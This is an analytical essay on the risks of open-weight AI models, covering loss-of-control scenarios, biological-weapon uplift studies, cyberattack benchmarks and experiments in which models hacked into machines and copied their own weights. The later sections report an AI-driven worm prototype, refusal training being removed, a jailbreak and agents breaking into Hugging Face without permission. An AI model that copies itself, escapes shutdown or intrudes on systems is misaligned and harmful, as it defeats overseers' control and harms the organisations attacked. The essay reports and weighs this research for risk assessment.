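Releasing a model openly makes it more likely to have a harmful goal and prevents the provider from shutting it down. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to survive without people. An operator can supply the objective by typing a sentence. Openness does much less to supply the other three, which depend on how capable the system is, and closed models are likely to acquire those abilities before open ones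 do.

If a system did take control, extinction would not have to follow quickly. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that humans would probably never regain control, which would give an AI system billions of years to carry out its plans. Isolated communities, the main obstacle to a pathogen causing extinction, would then offer little protection. This is a good answer to Vermeer's point about human adaptability, but it assumes that the system has already taken control.

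Closed developers can lose control as well. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes cases in which they did. But a company can shut down its own data centres. If thousands of people around the world are running the same open model, no single person can stop it, and analysts have found few good ways to deal with a rogue system that has spread widely. They have considered shutting down parts of the internet, or destroying electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion, but both would do great damage. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work covers what to do after an AI system has begun operating outside human control. He proposes planning how to contain the system and how to make institutions and infrastructure more resilient.

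In August 2024, the forum writer asked several researchers why they worried less about open models than about laboratories. Most expected loss of control to appear first in a stronger closed model, which would give everyone time to stop publishing similar open models. The writer doubts this would work because a laboratory might keep quiet about the problem, experts might disagree about whether the evidence was serious, another developer might publish anyway, and governments have not committed to intervene. If even one careless developer published such a model, anyone could download it.

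The case has become stronger since then. The writer relied on an estimate that open models were about a year behind closed ones, and the lag is now about four to six months. If a serious danger were discovered in a closed model, governments might have only that long to agree on a worldwide response before open models caught up.

Testing a model before release may not give enough warning either, because people can add abilities later. One commenter gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model by training it on about 1,000 worked examples, which nobody knew how to do when Meta released it.

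The best reply came from a researcher who works on control, who argued that it helps if the most powerful developers control their own systems, even when others do not. Those systems could defend against rogue ones and outcompete them for resources. That seems right about takeover, since a rogue system would have to defeat better-equipped opponents. It is less reassuring about biological weapons, which could do their damage before the defenders acted.

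### Speeding up a race

A release can raise the risk even if nobody misuses the published model. It might give a rival a starting point for a stronger system, or push a leading developer to hurry. This would lead to an existential catastrophe only if the release made development faster than it would otherwise have been, and developers became less careful as a result. A developer would then have to lose control of a system, or a government would have to use a system to seize power, and the outcome would have to be permanent.

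Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a country only two months ahead when it began building superintelligence would have no time to spare for safety, whereas a two-year lead might be enough. If open releases keep everyone within a few months of the leader, the leader has less time to slow down for safety. The forum writer is a little more optimistic about racing laboratories and governments, because they have money and good reasons to take at least basic precautions. Careless operators outside the laboratories may lack both the money and the reasons.

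Most people who download a large model lack the computing power to improve it much. A commenter on the essay about *AI 2027* described a partial exception, in which someone spent about $4,500 further training a small open model. It became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics but remained "hilariously awful" at everything else. Companies and governments with large data centres could do far more, but they also have the best chance of building a similar model without the release.

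The danger that worries Amodei most is an authoritarian government using superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress its own people, and he doesn't think this danger depends on whether models are open. In the Anthropic statement, he writes that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He also argues that Chinese companies catch up partly by distilling closed models, so closed models can contribute to the race too.

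### Defences that assume attackers lack the weights

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), by the same forum writer, criticises Amodei for not mentioning open models in an essay of nearly 20,000 words that set out his proposed defences. The writer argues that refusal training, filters and account bans fail against open models because they depend on attackers not having the weights.

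The argument is convincing about those measures, but the writer goes too far in saying that open models will probably undermine "most or all" of Amodei's defences. Amodei also wants companies that make custom DNA to check what customers order, and he supports early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. All of these would work just as well against someone with an open model, though many would take years to put in place, as Amodei says of defence in biology.

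The writer also disputes how much Amodei's plan to keep advanced chips from China would achieve. The writer says China, Russia and other authoritarian states already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. China could probably train the models it needs without open releases, so open models matter more to smaller dictatorships. It is hard to see how one of those could permanently threaten all of humanity.

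Kokotajlo suggests much stronger AI as a different defence. In an exchange the essay quotes, he imagines a minor laboratory in 2028 publishing a model as good as the closed models of early 2027. By then, he thinks, an "army of superintelligences" would probably catch any terrorists who used it. Even if the terrorists released mirror life, he thinks the superintelligences would know how to stop it or limit the damage. He said he was not confident about this.

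The writer objects that such protection would require worldwide surveillance within about two years, which no country could impose alone. The writer also notes that models can already help somewhat with biological weapons, while the superintelligent defenders do not exist.

Kokotajlo's defence depends on AI improving extremely fast. If it does, a lag of a few months could leave open models far weaker than the leading ones. If progress is slower, there could be several years in which open models are dangerous and the defenders are not much stronger. The essay on *AI 2027* points out that a deliberate slowdown at the leading laboratories could lengthen that period, because powerful defensive AI would arrive later.

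### How the disagreement looks in numbers

Someone who wants to estimate the risk from the pandemic route can give each event a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply them together. The chance of extinction is

P(extinction) = P(help) × P(attempt) × P(release) × P(pandemic) × P(no recovery).

The values below are invented. They describe what a worried person and a sceptic might expect in the five years after the release of a hypothetical future open model.

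| Event, given the ones above it | Worried | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives enough help to close the skill gap | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Someone who lacked only the skill makes a serious attempt | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| They make and release a working agent | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| It causes a worldwide catastrophe | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Humanity never recovers | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

The chance of an attempt depends on how many groups there are. If each has a 5% chance of trying, the sceptic, who thinks there is only one group, should put the chance of an attempt at 5%. The worried person, who thinks there are ten, should put it at 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

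Multiplying the first four values gives a 2% chance of catastrophe for the worried person and about 0.03%, or one in 3,200, for the sceptic. The two estimates differ by a factor of 64. The number of groups, which is Kokotajlo's question, contributes a factor of 8, as much as the other three events combined.

With the last value included, the worried person's estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent collapse is one in 1,000, and the sceptic's is one in 6.4 million. Their main disagreement is now about recovery. The sceptic's estimate would rise to one in 64,000 if they accepted the worried person's view of recovery, but only to one in 800,000 if they accepted the worried person's number of groups instead.

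The same method can estimate how much of the risk comes from openness. If the developer kept the model closed and its safeguards stopped eight of the worried person's ten groups, the chance of an attempt would fall to about 10%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 2% to 0.5%. Openness would then account for three-quarters of the risk, even though it would not affect whether humanity could recover.

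A calculation like this can give a result that is too high or too low. Splitting a story into more steps can make almost anything look improbable, especially if someone treats the steps as independent. For example, a model good enough to close the skill gap may also help the attacker avoid detection, so the later probabilities should be higher once the first event has happened. The calculation also covers only one route. For a rogue AI system, people would probably disagree about a different step. Humanity would have little chance of recovering once such a system had taken over, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether it could take over.

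## Do tests show that open models help people make biological weapons?

Tests show that AI models contain a lot of dangerous biological knowledge, and that open models contain most of it. No published test has shown that an open model would enable someone to make a biological weapon who would otherwise fail. The most informative experiment would give one group an open model with its safeguards removed, give a similar group only the internet, and compare what they could do in a laboratory. The closest experiment so far seems to be a trial that used closed models from the summer of 2025. The other evidence comes from exams given to the models, tests of which requests they refuse, and records of misuse.

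### How OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the model's two versions to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

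They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on specialist biology material and taught it to use a web browser better.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary one. They also compared it with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This is how the retrained gpt-oss did on OpenAI's own biology tests:

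| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (things specialists know but rarely write down) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (working out why an experiment failed) | Lower | Clearly higher |

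gpt-oss most likely scored below o3 because it was a weaker model to begin with. On general tests it was about as good as o4-mini, a smaller model in the same series as o3. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a great deal of the same kind of training, so Wallace and colleagues expected further training of this kind to improve particular skills but not to make the model much better overall. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, although they had created training data specifically for that task. OpenAI's removal of some biology from gpt-oss's original training data does not seem to explain the gap, because o4-mini had more of that data and did about equally well.

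Whether gpt-oss appears weaker than o3 depends on the tests used. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, and on average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold for biology, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This was reassuring about gpt-oss, but the margin was small. OpenAI was already treating another closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

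OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little biological capability to what was already available. On most of the tests, at least one other open model scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. The retrained version did somewhat better, but the researchers had not retrained the other models in the same way, so they probably overstated its advantage. OpenAI was evaluating a model it wanted to publish, but the unequal retraining made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

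Wallace and colleagues point out that comparing each model with the previous ones can miss a danger, because a long series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. They say developers should therefore consider a model's absolute risk as well. Every model in their comparison is now far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the result is weak evidence about today's best open models.

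The cybersecurity half of the study was less worrying. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. This barely improved its score on professional-level challenges, and the model still scored below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, which require a series of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. The trained model often mismanaged its time, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. These faults came from a general weakness at long tasks, which more hacking training could not fix. Open models have since improved a lot at such tasks.

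### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people instead of models. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless.

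The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

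AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed the step.

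After seeing the main results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or increased it more than two and a half times. They put the probability that AI helped at least somewhat at 85.5%.

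The trial could easily have missed a large effect, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. If AI doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group would succeed, or nine or ten people instead of five. A trial of this size would detect an effect that large only about 36% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

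Participants' accounts help explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as most helpful, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for assembling DNA, and novices could not always tell. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

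A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, practise using AI for longer, or already know some biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

None of the models in the trial was open. The strongest was probably GPT-5, which became available partway through. Kimi K2.6, an open model, slightly outscored GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026. If its skill in biology matches its general ability, the trial shows roughly how much it could help a novice. Kimi K3.1 Pro is well beyond that level, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

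### Why written tests give a more worrying picture

Novices with AI do much better when the task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without it. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the AI models working alone.

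A high score on a virology exam is weak evidence that a model would help a novice make a virus. A novice can copy a model's correct answer into a test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to do the procedure by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and ask a useful question about it.

Experts can do more with good advice than novices can. In a trial described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had 33 biologists with doctorates write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This trial, too, involved no laboratory work, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial measuring how much AI helps experts with this kind of work. This gap is serious because someone who already has most of the necessary skills needs much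 less help to become dangerous.

### What evaluators have found in newer open models

SaferAI, a French safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on biology and cybersecurity and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, so the estimated cybersecurity gap between those two models must be based on incomplete scores.

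The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a different result on refusals. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved writing attack software. CAISI gave it these tasks without saying the purpose was criminal, and someone who wants help with an attack could do the same. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like these ten.

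CAISI also put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2. It answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the model with its safety training intact and did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show how readily GLM-5.2 discusses dangerous biology but not how useful its answers would be.

CAISI's general science tests suggest that GLM-5.2 knows nearly as much science as closed models. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These tests don't cover weapons, but a model that is good at ordinary biology is likely to be good at the dangerous parts too, unless its developer has prevented this.

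RAND tested how well AI agents, including ones based on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, could do biosecurity-related tasks. The biodefence newsletter post *Five Things* (2026) says that GLM-5.1 did best of these three, and that open models are "getting scarily good at this". Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, and RAND did not try to get around the refusals. This can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is, because refusals hide what closed models can do. An attacker might still find a weaker open model more useful if the closed one refuses to help.

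According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard took about a week to persuade Kimi K2.6, an open model, to drop its restrictions. The model then offered to write a detailed plan for a biological attack. The offer is alarming, but it is little evidence that the model could write a plan that would work. Models can produce confident-sounding plans that fail, as some participants in the laboratory trial discovered with much simpler work.

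There is less evidence on whether the strongest open models help people make biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, but their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is about cyberattacks. A former American official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The Kimi K3 results came out within days, so governments can publish results faster when they choose to.

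More testing might not settle the question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing.

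Kimi K3 has since scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's general index, though unofficially. If the two are also similar in biology, anyone can now download a model whose developer might be unable to clear it by the same standard. However, failing to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than finding one, and a state programme already has scientists and laboratories.

### The scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned

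On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of Claude, describing the accounts it had banned. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) and other coverage emphasised the link to biological weapons. The report is the best public evidence of what people have tried to do with a leading model, but it is less clear-cut than the headlines suggest.

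Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five biology cases, all involving researchers doing advanced work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that users got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. Scientists do such research legally in some places, partly to prepare for future outbreaks.

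Anthropic did not claim that anyone had tried to make a weapon. It called the people involved "working scientists" and wrote "We do not assert that they intended harm", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Hiding one's purpose is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude would have to hide something to use it.

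The cases show that skilled people find these models useful enough for advanced biology to go to some trouble to get access, but not how much Claude advanced their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the biology safeguards on the company's 2025 models were weaker and meant mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer assumes this about its current models. None of the biology cases involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos.

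Nobody monitors downloaded models in this way, so the lack of similar reports about open models is almost no evidence of how often people misuse them. Banned users can also switch to a downloaded model. In one of the report's cases about conventional weapons, a user in China was already running a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to target air defences. Anthropic could not stop the user from running that model by banning the account.

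### Groups that have tried before

Terrorists and criminals have rarely used biological weapons and have killed few people with them. Three cases from the past half-century stand out.

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack, was much more ambitious. It had plenty of money, and a former graduate student in virology helped run its biological programme. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. In one attack in Tokyo, it sprayed a practically harmless strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines.

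In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before he could stand trial. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

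The deadliest of these attacks killed five people, and none used a disease that could have caused a pandemic. Aum's failure suggests that money, a trained biologist and a willingness to kill are not enough, which is a reasonable ground for scepticism. But Aum also made mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, and a language model is the kind of adviser it lacked. These cases are a useful starting point for an estimate because they show how hard biological attacks were before AI, but they cannot show how much AI has changed that.

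If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker worked in one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world and already had the skill that the disturbed loner of the usual story would need from a model. Together with Anthropic's five cases, this suggests that evaluators should worry at least as much about trained scientists as about beginners, but the only large laboratory trial involved beginners.

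### How far this is from extinction

None of these studies tested whether a model could help someone create a disease that could kill everyone. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping novices create known threats. The most successful participants in the laboratory trial made a harmless virus, using equipment and materials that someone else had paid for. Even the experts in Anthropic's trial, who had a stronger model than any open one then available, did not produce a plan that would fully work.

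Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a pandemic pathogen, so they have to use harmless viruses and written questions. Direct evidence of an extinction-level capability would therefore be very difficult to collect, even if a model had one. The first warning would probably be a change in what experts can do, such as a small team using a model to give a virus properties that only a large institute could have given it before. Current tests might miss this because they mostly measure beginners' laboratory work and experts' written answers.

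The evidence gives some reason to worry that open models could make it easier for skilled people to work with known pathogens, and an attack with one of these could be catastrophic. There is no published evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro, or any other open model, could help someone make a disease capable of ending humanity.

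## What can open models do in cyberattacks, or acting without human control?

Researchers can test a model's hacking more directly than its work on biological weapons, because they can let it attack a practice network and see how far it gets. In such tests, the best open models of mid-2026 did roughly as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In experiments, open models have also broken into other machines and copied themselves there without human help, but only when researchers had made those machines easy to break into.

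### How the AI Security Institute compared open and closed models

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. The comparison covers two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June and DeepSeek V4-Pro from April.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A technical person who knows little about security can do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

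AISI also tested models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The one it reports in detail, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best closed model at hacking. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just struggles with long tasks.

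The lag had shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figure, because AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Even a model that often fails can be useful to an attacker who can afford dozens of attempts.

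AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. A model can be further behind in some abilities than in others. CAISI, which tests models for the American government, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but that its overall ability was level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put it about four months behind at hacking and six months behind in general. Its lag in biology could differ from both.

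### Has an open model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

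A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. These networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

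If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, one would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI said its comparison could not predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved much faster than earlier models. If Mythos Preview represented an extra six months of ordinary progress, open developers who kept improving at the ordinary rate would need six months longer than usual to match it.

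At first, open models seemed far behind the leading models in cyberattacks. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said Mythos was distinguished by its ability to turn a suspected flaw into a working attack. "Nothing open-weight is close to that", he told the trade publication SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming*. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

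Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and launched it in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their main evidence is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). That difference could easily be due to chance.

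GLM-5.3 also helped Anthropic's researchers find previously unknown flaws and build a working attack on a browser. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built another attack from published flaws for $20.40, using eight hours of computer time and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 has crossed the Mythos threshold, but he draws a much calmer conclusion from it.

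GLM-5.3 does less well on broader tests. It is the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its score matches those of closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests that open models lag behind closed ones by up to eight months.

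In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in public code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so memory may also have raised the scores of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

The gap is smaller in one comparison of attacks on networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in tests by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated corporate networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted security model. But the models were following multi-step instructions, which may be easier than planning a whole attack.

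So an open model has probably matched Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, about four months after Anthropic announced it. No open model seems to have finished The Last Ones, and probably none is as good as Mythos Preview at attacking a whole network.

Closed models have meanwhile advanced well beyond Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run of a harder AISI test with a properly secured network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

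GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one will be able to do the same between January and April 2027.

### A prototype that spreads by itself

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms use a fixed list of security flaws, so people can stop them by fixing those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine it targets. The worm runs the model on machines it has taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access to the model.

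They released the prototype on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for a week, then repeated this until they had done it 15 times. It took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. In some runs it reached seven generations, meaning copies of copies. It also took advantage of three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading about them. (The paper gives the share of the network it took control of as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.)

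The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Researchers had mostly thought such models were too weak to be much of a threat. Guan and colleagues think that small models make good enough decisions but lack specialist knowledge, and that other software can supply it. If they are right, tests of a model by itself will underestimate what a skilled attacker could build with it.

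The researchers had added common security flaws to the machines, so the prototype would probably spread to a much smaller share of a real network. But they left out features that would make it harder to detect, which a criminal would want. They published the work before it had passed peer review, and withheld the software and many details.

### Can an open model copy itself and keep going?

The prototype worm mostly tested spreading through a network. Researchers who worry about loss of control also want to know whether a model can copy its own weights to another computer and run there. To do this, it would need to get into the computer, move a very large amount of data and set everything up correctly.

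In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told several models to do all of this. The open models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model instead. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 48 | 16 | 33% |
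| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, though there were so few attempts that the true rates could be quite different. If refusals count as attempts, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% and GPT-5.4 in 15%. Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and GPT-5, from August 2025, never did.

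In another experiment, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy making the next. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third copy.

These were real machines in separate countries, but the researchers had rented them for the experiment and given each a simple flaw. The machines had no defences and held login details that machines in ordinary use would rarely expose. The model also did not have to search for its next target. On the open internet, it would have to find a machine that it could break into and that had enough computing power to run it. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, since few machines on the internet have suitable GPUs.

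A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 33%, that takes more than three attempts per copy. In Qwen3.5's longer chains, the success rate fell to 6% by the third copy, which would require about 17 attempts. A copy would likely have time for that many, because each attempt takes less than an hour and companies typically need days to notice an intruder. But the success rate against ordinary servers is unknown and probably much lower than either rate.

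The experiments test what models can do when told to, so they don't show how likely models are to try it on their own. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though models' success rate at the skills involved rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, another group found that more than half of the models it tested would try to copy themselves when under pressure in their work.

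### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case of AI agents attacking a company without permission involved closed models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face's systems and accessed some internal data and login credentials. OpenAI said the agents used "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The company brought in outside experts to examine the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

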